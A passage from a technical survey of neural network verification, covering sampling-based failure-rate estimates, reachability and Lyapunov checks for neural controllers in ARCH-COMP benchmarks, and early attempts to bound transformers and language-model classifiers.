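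The advantage is harder to guarantee when there are many inputs. One measure of unevenness is the largest difference between a box's share of the points and its share of the volume. According to *Neural Low-Discrepancy Sequences* (2025), this is of the order of (log N)^d/N for the first N points of such a sequence with d inputs. With 30 inputs, as in SafeNLP, that expression keeps growing until N reaches e³⁰, about 10¹³. The points may well be more even than the formula guarantees.

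SobolBox then works as follows:

1. It runs the network on the Sobol points and stops if one of them is a counterexample.
2. It selects the points with the most extreme outputs and tries to improve on them. One optimiser moves a swarm of points towards the best ones found so far, and another climbs from a single point.
3. It checks the improved points and searches for counterexamples close to them.
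4. It takes the smallest and largest values it has found for each output as the network's range. If no output in this range would break the property, it answers "unsat", and otherwise "unknown".

This assumes that failures lie near the extremes of the output, which is reasonable for many properties. But if the search misses an extreme, the range in step 4 is too narrow and the "unsat" result may be false.

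An earlier tool wrongly reported that at least one property held. Das (2025), in *BoxRL-NNV*, tested it on 50 combinations of ACAS Xu networks and properties, using 20 sample points per input followed by local optimisation. In 319 seconds without a graphics processor, it reported that 20 properties held and 15 were violated, and left 15 undecided. The 20 include property 2 for networks 4,1 and 5,1 (the numbers stand for the previous advice and the time left). Both are among the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues had checked, and the 2026 competition results include counterexamples to property 2 for 34 of the 36. One of the remaining two is network 3,3, for which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, confirmed the property with a formal verifier. That leaves only one other network without a counterexample,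 so the property can't hold for both 4,1 and 5,1.

### SobolBox in the competition

SobolBox came 12th of 13 tools. In the main track, it entered 11 of the 24 benchmarks and settled 559 of their 1,794 instances (31%), with 355 counterexamples and 204 "unsat" answers. SuperSimple's gradient search found nearly three times as many counterexamples, although SuperSimple also entered more benchmarks. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, so it can't compute exact gradients from the weights.

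Ladner and colleagues list two incorrect results for SobolBox. Even if both were false "unsat" answers, the other tools would not have contradicted about 99% of its "unsat" answers. Das's description of these answers as "high-confidence but unsound" therefore seems fair for these benchmarks. But these results don't give an error rate for a new network.

The scoring also rewards such answers, because a wrong one loses only as many points as 15 correct ones earn. That risk is sensible in a competition but hard to justify for a network used in an aircraft.

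### Reaching rare failures in stages

Random testing is inefficient when failures are rare, because almost every test passes and adds little information. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with *multilevel splitting*, a technique from the 1950s that breaks one rare event into several common ones.

Suppose the limit for the small network is 1.9999, which only one input in 40,000 exceeds. The method first draws, say, 1,000 random inputs and finds the level that the highest tenth of the outputs exceed, which is about 1.63. It discards the other inputs, copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and moves each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes the output back below 1.63. The highest tenth of the new group lies above 1.96. The next two levels are about 1.996 and 1.9996, and a quarter of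 the last group exceeds 1.9999. The estimated failure rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.000025,

which is one in 40,000.

Estimating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about nine such stages. With 1,000 inputs per stage and 100 moves for each, this requires under a million runs of the network, compared with 3 billion for plain testing. The inputs in the last group are also real counterexamples.

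If the property is true, the levels approach the limit but never reach it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, and treat the failure rate as zero. This is weaker than the 3/n rule, which holds for any network. Multilevel splitting also depends on the random moves exploring each level well. If the failures form a small peak away from the other high outputs, the early stages may discard every sample near it.

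### Mapping the safe part of a region

A failure rate doesn't show where the failures are. ε-ProVe, a method by Marzari and colleagues, finds boxes of inputs in which the network is probably safe. It draws 3,500 inputs from the input region and marks the region safe if they all pass, or unsafe if they all fail. If the results are mixed, it cuts the region in half and tests each half the same way, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

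The tool labels a box "safe" using a general form of the 3/n rule. If n sampled inputs all pass, then with confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a share R of the box is safe. The chance of a mistake grows with the number of boxes tested, which can reach thousands, so the tool takes more samples from each box to compensate. With R = 99.5%, a single box needs 1,379 samples for 99.9% confidence, while 10,000 boxes need 3,216 each for the same confidence across all of them.

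The table compares ε-ProVe's results with exact counting, which runs a formal verifier on every box, or with a million random tests.

| Network | Safe share, ε-ProVe | Time | Safe share, other method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 78.5% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact) | 234 min |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 64.7% | 61 s | 67.6% (random tests) | 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 2,1, property 2 | 97.5% | 27 s | 99.25% (random tests) | 0.6 s |
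| ACAS Xu 3,3, property 2 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% (random tests) | 0.5 s |

Plain random tests are faster and more accurate than ε-ProVe if only the failure rate is needed. ε-ProVe is useful for finding the areas where a network needs retraining. An exact verifier would report only that network 2,1 violates property 2, while the third row also shows that the violations cover less than 1% of the region.

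Marking a box as safe doesn't prove that every input in it passes. If 0.01% of the inputs in a box fail, 3,500 random tests will find none of them about 70% of the time, and the tool will mark the box as safe. This is consistent with the tool's guarantee, which allows up to 0.5% of each safe box to fail.

Marzari's *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* uses sampling inside bound propagation to estimate the limits on the hidden neurons. The resulting bounds are tighter, but they are sound only with some probability. If the sampled values of both weighted sums in the small network lay between −1.8 and 1.8, the upper line would be z/2 + 0.9 instead of z/2 + 1, and the limit on y would fall from 3 to 2.8. But the new line is below the ReLU near z = 2, where it gives 1.9 instead of 2.

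### Conformal inference

NNV and n2v base their sampling mode on *conformal inference*, which turns sampled outputs into a set that will contain a new output with a stated probability. The user chooses a distribution of inputs over the region, draws m inputs from it, and gives each output a score for how unusual it is. The scores are then sorted from smallest to largest, and the one at rank ℓ becomes the threshold. Let ε be the share of new outputs that may exceed it. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, state the guarantee in two layers:

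with confidence 1 − B, a new input from the same distribution has a score no higher than the threshold with probability above 1 − ε.

Here B is the probability that a random number from the beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ is at most 1 − ε.

The beta distribution arises because we can replace each score by the share of all possible scores that lie below it. For any network, these shares behave like m random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The guarantee fails only if the number at rank ℓ is below 1 − ε, so that at most m − ℓ numbers lie above 1 − ε. With m = 8,000, ℓ = 7,999 and ε = 0.001, we expect eight numbers above 0.999. The chance of getting at most one is 0.3%, so the confidence is 99.7%. If we use the largest score (ℓ = m), the confidence is 1 − (1 − ε)^m, the same formula as for a series of passed tests.

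Many uses of conformal inference guarantee coverage only on average over all the samples one might have drawn. With the largest score as the threshold, 999 samples are enough for 99.9% average coverage. But there is a 37% chance of drawing 999 samples whose threshold covers less than 99.9% of new inputs. The two-layer version avoids this by using more samples.

For the small network, y can serve as the score. With 8,000 samples, the second-largest y is typically about 1.999, much closer to the true maximum of 2 than CROWN's limit of 3 is. But in practically every run, the true maximum lies outside the conformal range, because the method leaves out a small share of the outputs and the worst ones are likely to be among them.

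### Networks that label every pixel

Hashemi and colleagues tested conformal inference on segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to each pixel. A guarantee for the whole image must cover all of the network's outputs at once, and there may be millions. They give each image a single score based on its largest error over all outputs, after scaling each error by its usual size. Adding up a separate chance of error for each pixel would give a total too large to be useful.

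On its own, this often produces a box that is far too wide. Hashemi and colleagues therefore run the network on about 4,000 further samples, compress the outputs to fewer dimensions, and take the shape formed by all their weighted averages. For each of the 8,000 calibration samples, they find the closest point in this shape and use the remaining error as that sample's score. They then enlarge the shape by the threshold error to get the final set. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest score of its original class in this set is higher than the highest score of any other class.

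The table shows the networks and the average times on a machine with 112 processor cores and 48 GB of graphics memory. The test on the Cityscapes network used the simple box.

| Images | Parameters | Inputs | Outputs | Calibration samples | Guaranteed share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Eye scans (OCTA-500) | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
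| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 2.1 million | 8.3 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 6.3 million | 2.5 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

The confidence was 99.7% in each case. α,β-CROWN and the exact methods in NNV ran out of memory on the first three networks, so a statistical guarantee was the only kind available for those networks and regions.

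Hashemi and colleagues also checked one CamVid image with a million new samples. About three in a million fell outside the computed set, while the guarantee allows up to a thousand in a million. The set was roughly twice as wide as the range of outputs they observed, so the method is still conservative.

Hashemi and colleagues also compared their method, conformal inference, with randomized smoothing on Cityscapes. At a Euclidean distance of 0.82, the better of two smoothing methods left 28% of the pixels undecided, and conformal inference only 0.08%. These figures measure different things, because smoothing covers every change up to that distance, whereas Hashemi and colleagues draw the changes at random. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a random change of length 0.82 spread over 6.3 million values alters each by about 0.0003, less than a tenth of a brightness step. Random changes this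 small are unlikely to alter the labels of many pixels. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a uniform distribution, but they still call the altered images adversarial examples, which makes the result sound stronger than it is.

### The dispute over input distributions

Researchers disagree about whether a failure rate is a good substitute for a proof. Webb and colleagues argue that for many applications, full verification is "neither necessary nor realistically achievable". Their example is a network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car. Nobody can train such a network to be free of errors, so the manufacturer learns nothing new when a verifier finds one counterexample. The manufacturer needs to know whether errors are rare enough, as with any other component that can fail.

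Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that local robustness is too strict, because it counts a failure even at an input that would almost never occur, and too weak, because it covers only the neighbourhoods of chosen inputs. They propose drawing pairs of inputs x and x′ from the distribution of inputs the network will receive in use. For pairs that are close together, the outputs should differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs, with probability at least 1 − ε.

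The objection is that someone has to supply this distribution. An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random, and adversarial examples can be so rare that random noise never produces one, as in the digit network that Szegedy and colleagues tested. Even without an attacker, conditions change. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, but the resulting failure rate may then differ greatly from the one users experience. For example, ACAS Xu network 2,1 violates property 2 on 0.75% of inputs spread evenly over the region, but the rate could be close to 100% if real encounters were concentrated where it fails.

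If the distribution of inputs changes but no set of inputs becomes more than c times as likely as before, the failure rate rises by at most a factor of c. A network with a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ therefore stays below 10⁻⁴ when c is 100. But an attacker who always sends the same bad input makes c practically infinite, and then no number of random tests can give a useful bound on the failure rate.

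Some methods relax the assumption of a single known distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks* describes a sampling method for *probability boxes*, which set upper and lower limits on the input probabilities, and tests it on ACAS Xu. Hashemi and colleagues mention a version of conformal inference that covers a range of distributions, but leave it to future work. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues draw inputs at random and check local robustness around each one. The number of samples they need doesn't depend on the number of inputs or classes. Their approach fits cases where an attacker can slightly alter a typical photograph but can't choose the photograph. Certified accuracy similarly combines a proof for each test image with a statistic over the images.

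Failure rates are most useful when inputs vary by chance and engineers have measured how, as with sensor noise or small differences between manufactured parts. They also help engineers compare two networks that both violate a property and decide where to retrain. They are a poor basis for trusting a malware classifier or a spam filter, because the people who write malware and spam look for inputs that get through. For networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, there is little reason to settle for a rate, because α,β-CROWN can prove most of the true properties in seconds.

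Whether a failure rate is acceptable also depends on how often the network is used. A rate of one in a million is excellent for a machine that makes a hundred decisions a day, but a service with a billion daily requests would fail a thousand times a day, which is why rare outputs of language models are a concern. For a controller, the failure rate per input may also be a poor guide to the rate per journey. Consecutive inputs are similar, so a vehicle that enters a failing part of the region may stay there for many decisions in a row.

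## Neural controllers: verifying behaviour over time

The competition benchmark LSNC-ReLU uses a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone that moves only in a vertical plane. The controller's six inputs are the drone's horizontal position, height and tilt, and how fast each of these is changing. The controller sets the thrust, the drone moves, and the drone's new state becomes the next input. The task is to verify that the drone always settles at its target, and limits on a single output of the controller aren't enough to show that.

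A loose bound affects only one run of an image classifier, but in a feedback loop it also affects later runs. If a verifier overestimates the range of the controller's outputs, it also overestimates the range of the next states. The input region for the next run is then too large, more neurons are unstable, and the bounds get looser still. This can continue over many runs. A cruise controller that acts every 0.1 seconds runs 50 times in five seconds, and a controller that balances a pole on a cart by acting every 0.02 seconds runs 500 times in ten seconds.

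### Following the set of possible states

*Reachability analysis* takes a set of possible starting states and computes, for each later time, a set that includes every state the system could be in. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the whole period.

Suppose a controller and its machine together turn the state (p, q) into

p′ = 0.6p − 0.6q and q′ = 0.6p + 0.6q.

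Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the target at (0, 0) and brings it about 15% closer. Suppose p and q both start between −1 and 1. The simplest method keeps one interval for each variable. The largest possible value of both p′ and q′ is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the intervals grow by 20% at every step.

| Step | Range of p and q, boxed at every step | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
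| 2 | ±1.44 | ±0.72 |
| 4 | ±2.07 | ±0.52 |
| 10 | ±6.19 | ±0.19 |

After one step, the true set of reachable states is a square rotated 45 degrees. The smallest axis-aligned box around it has twice its area, and the next step treats the extra states as reachable. Researchers call this the *wrapping effect*.

The remedy is to store each value as a formula in the starting state. After two steps, p is −0.72 times the original q, and q is 0.72 times the original p, because the other terms cancel. Zonotopes can track such formulas, and so can *Taylor models*, which consist of a polynomial in the starting state and an interval for the remaining error. With a real controller, unstable neurons and curved motion add some error at every step, so the computed sets usually still become too large, but much more slowly.

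### Four tools on twelve benchmarks

ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" for tools that verify systems moving in continuous time, has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks. In most of these, the controller reads the system's state at fixed intervals and holds its output until the next reading, while the system follows differential equations. A tool therefore has to bound both the network's output and the system's motion between readings.

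CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides. CROWN-Reach, from the group behind α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the motion. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the motion. immrax is often very fast, but it assumes that the controller reacts continuously. The table shows how many seconds each tool took for a proof. A dash means no result.

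| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 | 135 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
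| Cart with pole | 4 | 227, smaller start | unknown | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | unknown | – |

Some benchmarks have several versions, making 23 instances in total. Counting both proofs and violations, CORA settled 21 of them, and CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 22 it reported. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour on the quadrotor because it had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts.

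Training for verifiability helps with controllers too. The two navigation controllers steer the same robot past the same obstacle, but the developers trained one on whole sets of states instead of single states, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other.

CORA's proof for the cart covers only 40% of each starting interval, so it covers less than 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make this benchmark difficult. No tool proved the docking property, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the other craft. Sasaki and colleagues think the limit's nonlinear formula is the reason, but the small margin probably matters too. At the nearest and fastest starting state, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach did find a proof when its developers halved the starting velocities.

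The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The benchmarks and nearly all the answers were the same as in 2025, but JuliaReach was two to four times faster on several benchmarks.

### Branch and bound across time steps

α,β-CROWN applies branch and bound to a single network. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends the idea to feedback loops with a program called CLIPPER, which lays out all the time steps as one long network. Each step contains a copy of the controller and linear bounds on the machine's equations. CLIPPER can then work back from a late state to the starting state, as CROWN works back from the output to the input, and terms from different steps can cancel. Because this takes more computation, CLIPPER first computes a box around the possible states at every step and uses the longer calculation only where the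 boxes are too loose.

When the bounds still aren't enough, CLIPPER can split a neuron, a starting interval, or the range of a state variable at a later step. On two benchmarks, with the same number of subproblems, allowing splits at later steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took 15% to 25% longer.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from ARCH-COMP 2025, which they converted to discrete time steps. They count ten as solved by CLIPPER and eight by CORA. But four of CLIPPER's ten have false properties, and for those "solved" means only that CLIPPER computed the sets of states. Of the eight true properties, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on cruise control and CORA took 60, but CLIPPER was three and fourteen times slower than CORA on the two navigation controllers. The likely reason is the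 wrapping effect, since the robot's turns rotate the set of states and CLIPPER reports each set as a box.

### One check for all future time

Reachability analysis covers a limited period. A *Lyapunov function* can cover all future time with a single check. It is a function V that gives each state a number, somewhat like an amount of energy, and it has to meet two conditions:

- V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else.
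- V(x′) < V(x) for every state x in the region except the target, where x′ is the state one step later.

The region consists of all states in a given box for which V(x) is below some limit c. The verifier must also show that x′ stays in the box. A state that starts in the region then never leaves it, because V falls at every step and so stays below c. If V and the system's equations are continuous and the limit c properly closes off the region, the state also approaches the target.

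For the rotating example, V = p² + q² works:

V(x′) = 0.36(p − q)² + 0.36(p + q)² = 0.72·V(x).

V falls by 28% at every step, no matter how many steps are taken. This is a stronger result than the boxes could give, since they had grown to ±6.19 after ten steps.

Finding V is difficult. If we had tried |p| + |q| instead, the check would have failed, because the state (1, 0) moves to (0.6, 0.6) and the sum rises from 1 to 1.2. A failed check therefore doesn't show that the controller is bad. For LSNC-ReLU, the developers trained V together with the controller, and nobody has to trust that training because the verifier checks the result.

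### Joining controller, drone and V

An ordinary verifier accepts a network, a region and a property, so the developers have to put the whole problem into that form. The joined network works as follows:

1. The controller computes an action from the state x.
2. A model of the drone computes the next state x′ from x and the action.
3. Two identical copies of V compute V(x) and V(x′).
4. The output includes V(x) and the change V(x′) − V(x).

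A quadrotor's equations contain sines and cosines. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark approximates these with a small trained ReLU network, so ReLU is the only nonlinear function in the joined network. Each instance covers a random ring of states, c1 < V(x) < c2, and a state in the ring where V does not fall is a counterexample.

A proof for one ring shows only that V falls while the state is in that ring. Proving stability requires rings that cover the whole region and a separate argument close to the target. There, V and its change are both nearly zero, so even slightly loose bounds can't show that V falls.

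The cersyve benchmark uses a similar construction for safety alone. A trained function marks a set of states as safe, and the verifier has to prove that no state in the set breaks the safety constraint and that every state in the set leads to another state in the set. The system then stays safe indefinitely, though it may never reach a target. The benchmark includes nine control tasks, and each network already contains the controller and the equations of motion.

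### Cutting away what is already proved

For these problems, verifiers usually split the input box instead of the neurons. The regions are wide, so many neurons are unstable, and splitting a neuron resolves only that one. Halving an input's interval can tighten the bounds on the controller, the drone model and both copies of V at once. With only six inputs, the number of boxes is manageable at first, but halving every interval four times gives almost 17 million.

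*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by using information that the verifier would otherwise discard. A bound that is too loose to prove the property for a whole box often still proves it for part of the box.

The small network from earlier sections shows how this works. For the property y ≤ 2.5, CROWN gave y ≤ x1 + 2. This is at most 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so three quarters of the square need no further work. The verifier shrinks the box to x1 between 0.5 and 1 and computes the bounds again. Both weighted sums now lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2, so the upper line for each neuron becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and

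y ≤ 0.8(x1 + x2) + 0.8(x1 − x2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property after two bound calculations, without any splitting.

In general, the unproved part of a box satisfies a linear inequality a1·x1 + … + an·xn + c ≤ 0. To find a new upper limit for an input xi with a positive coefficient, the program sets every other input to the value that minimises its term, then solves for xi. A negative coefficient gives a new lower limit in the same way. Zhou and colleagues call this *relaxed clipping*. It takes very little compute, but some inequalities don't let it shrink the box. For example, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 cuts the square in half along a diagonal, and the smallest box around the remaining triangle is the whole square.

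*Complete clipping* instead applies the inequality when it computes the limits on individual neurons, using a multiplier like the one in β-CROWN. With one inequality, the best multiplier is either 0 or one of at most n other values, so the program can find it exactly by sorting these values. With several inequalities, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test on an ACAS Xu instance, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial optimiser Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

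The table shows the results for 40 properties from lsnc, an older competition benchmark of the same kind as LSNC-ReLU.

| Method | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million | 99 s |
| Relaxed clipping after each split | 66.4 million | 98 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but cut the time by only about a quarter, because each remaining subproblem took much longer. The time without clipping appears to come from the 2024 competition, so the hardware may also have differed. On NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, complete clipping needed slightly fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long.

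The benefit of clipping was clearest on harder tasks. For a two-dimensional quadrotor with a very large state box, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. For a version of the task with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems.

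Even these long runs checked only narrow bands of V, from 0.2 to 0.20001 for the first quadrotor and from 2.0 to 2.1 for the second. If V falls throughout such a band, a state that moves continuously can't cross it outward. That keeps the drone in the region, but proving that it approaches the target would also require checking the states further in.

### The model and the machine

A proof about a controller applies to the equations given to the verifier, which a real machine never follows exactly. In LSNC-ReLU, the ReLU network only approximates the quadrotor's equations, and those equations themselves describe an idealised drone that moves only within a single plane.

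Modelling choices that look minor can reverse a verification result. In ARCH-COMP's single-pendulum benchmark, a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds must keep the pendulum within a given range of angles from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does, but immrax, which models the same controller as reacting continuously, found a violation.

The property also failed in Akinwande and colleagues' discrete-time version, as did two properties of a cart on a spring that all four ARCH-COMP tools had proved. The conversion to discrete time assumes that rates of change stay constant during each step, which lasts half a second for these two properties. Without control, ten such steps would roughly triple the cart's swing, whereas a frictionless cart would actually keep swinging equally far.

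The system being verified can also include a person. ARCH-COMP includes VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The benchmark tests whether following the advice keeps the aircraft apart, which the ACAS Xu proofs left open. In one case, the pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above the other aircraft and descends at 22.5 feet per second. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the two stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations that the advice permits. They do not stay that far apart if the pilot always chooses the permitted acceleration that brings them closest together.

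Engineers usually handle such gaps by adding a *disturbance* w to the equations. The next state becomes x′ = f(x, u) + w, where u is the controller's action, and the verifier must prove the property for every w up to a stated size. If the model's error never exceeds that size, the proof also holds for the machine.

This makes the result weaker. Suppose w can change p′ and q′ in the rotating example by up to 0.1 each. Every step still shrinks the distance to the target by 15%, but the disturbance can add up to 0.14, so V is certain to fall only at distances above about 0.93. One can prove that the state ends up roughly that close to the target, but not that it gets all the way there. Halving the disturbance would halve this distance.

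Disturbances also make the computation harder because w can differ at every step, so CLIPPER's long network has separate disturbance inputs for each step. The unicycle benchmark has four state variables and 50 steps, so even one disturbance per step adds 50 inputs, far too many to split. JuliaReach avoided this by treating the disturbance as an unknown constant, which covers a steady error but not a changing one. The disturbance in this benchmark is also tiny, since over the full ten seconds it can change the speed by at most 0.001, a tenth of the uncertainty in the starting speed.

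Verification can't determine how large a disturbance to assume, so someone has to choose the size. If it is too small, the proof doesn't cover the real machine, while even a good controller may fail the check if it is too large. Measurements can show how much the machine has differed from the model so far, but not that it will never differ by more.

Verifying a controller that uses a camera also requires a model of the camera. The LinearizeNN benchmark includes a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from images. An image generator produces these images from four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings. The input region then has four dimensions instead of one for each pixel, but a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

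## Language models: what can be verified so far

Text has no natural intervals, because no word lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Verifiers for language models therefore work with the numbers that a model computes from text. The model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of numbers set during training. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its smallest version has 768 numbers per embedding and 124 million parameters.

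GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every input to prove a property of them all. They instead approximate the model by a machine with finitely many states, which is easier to analyse. But their translation covers only models with one layer, and it builds a table with a row for every string up to a chosen length. For GPT-2's vocabulary, a table of strings of up to two tokens would need 2.5 billion rows. Most researchers instead choose a region in the space of embeddings, where the methods for boxes and balls still work.

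### A box around a sentence

The competition benchmark SafeNLP is a small example. It has two classifiers that could screen messages to a chatbot. One deals with users who ask whether they are talking to a robot, the other with medical queries. Each has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. As Ladner and colleagues describe, the developers made the regions as follows:

1. They took a sentence that the classifier should accept and produced reworded versions, by changing letters or words and by having a language model rephrase it.
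2. They turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, using Sentence-BERT, a language model that gives a whole sentence a single embedding.
3. They drew the smallest box that contains all these points.

The property is that the classifier accepts every point in the box. With a limit of 20 seconds per box, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 61% of the 1,080 boxes, even though the developers had trained the classifiers on attacks inside such boxes.

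Each counterexample the verifier returns is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces them. A 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners, far more than the number of rewordings used to draw it. The 61% figure therefore doesn't show how many sentences have a rewording that fools the classifier.

A paraphrase can also fall outside the box. The developers could include only the rewordings they generated, so a user who writes in slang may produce a point that the proof doesn't cover. A larger box would include more paraphrases, but also more points that match no sentence. The proof also leaves out Sentence-BERT, the much larger network that first turns the user's words into numbers.

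Another type of region allows each word to change separately. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, draw a box around the embeddings of a word and up to eight similar words. With nine choices per word, a sentence of 20 words has about 10¹⁹ versions, and 20 such boxes cover them all. *NLP Verification* (2024), by SafeNLP's developers, describes earlier work of this kind, including DeepT, a tool that uses zonotopes to certify transformers against synonym swaps. It also mentions a different property, that a model should not become more confident when someone deletes words from its input. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) argues for certificates against synonym swaps in detecting toxic language and gender bias.

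### Why attention is hard to bound

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. Each layer has an ordinary feedforward part, which handles every token separately, and an *attention* part, which moves information between tokens. An attention part contains several *heads*, and each head computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. For the token it is working on, it then does the following:

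1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of each token it can draw on, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives a score for each of those tokens.
2. It turns the scores a1, …, an into weights with a function called *softmax*. The weight of token j is e^(aj) divided by e^(a1) + … + e^(an), so the weights add up to 1.
3. It outputs the average of the values, using these weights.

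In attention, the verifier has to multiply a query by a key when both depend on the input, whereas in an ordinary ReLU network it only has to multiply uncertain values by known weights.

Suppose q lies between 1 and 3, and so does k. Since neither q − 1 nor k − 1 can be negative, their product can't be either. Multiplying out (q − 1)(k − 1) ≥ 0 gives a lower bound on qk, and (3 − q)(k − 1) ≥ 0 gives an upper bound in the same way:

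q + k − 1 ≤ qk ≤ q + 3k − 3.

Both bounds are linear, so a method like CROWN can carry them through the network. At q = k = 2 they give 3 and 5, and the true product is 4. At q = k = 3 the lower bound is 5, although the true product is 9. This error of 4 is the largest possible here and equals the product of the two interval widths. Halving both widths would cut it to 1. But a single attention score in GPT-2 sums 64 such products, and their errors can add up.

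*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) uses linear bounds for the products and divisions in attention, which it calls the most challenging part to verify. More than one such bound is valid, as with the lower line for ReLU. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, proposes two families of bounds with adjustable parameters.

Softmax adds a division by an uncertain sum, and a verifier can miss proofs if it doesn't use the fact that the resulting attention weights add up to 1. Suppose it has found that the three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these limits don't prove that the first token always gets the most attention, because the first two weights could both be 0.5. But the three lower limits already add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and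 0.2, and the first token always gets the most attention.

Most transformers also use *layer normalisation*, which divides a token's numbers by their standard deviation and so adds another division by an uncertain number. Memory also limits verification. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that standard programs for CROWN and α-CROWN need all weights and bound coefficients in the memory of one graphics processor. The paper adapts two techniques that developers use to train large models on several processors.

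The competition's transformers are much smaller than language models. They have about 70,000 parameters, and the smallest GPT-2 has more than 1,600 times as many. The competition's models classify small images, cut into four or sixteen patches that serve as tokens. One has two layers and the other three, with three attention heads each, and the developers replaced layer normalisation with a version that is easier to bound. Even so, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the instances unsettled. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the verification of transformers as "at a very early stage".

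### GPT-2, one layer at a time

The work on GPT-2 in 2026 is mostly in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network computes its answers. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to approximate part of the model using neurons, called *features*, that are mostly off and easier to label. The second network can be a *sparse autoencoder*, which reproduces the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, or a *transcoder*, which reproduces the output of a layer's feedforward part. Because the features belong to the second network, researchers who study them need to know how far it can differ from the model.

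Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compute limits on this difference. They put the original part and its imitation side by side, subtract one output from the other, and use zonotopes to find the smallest δ for which they can prove that no number in the result exceeds δ anywhere in the region. They also use a gradient attack to find inputs in the region where the difference is large. The true worst case lies between the largest difference the attack finds and δ.

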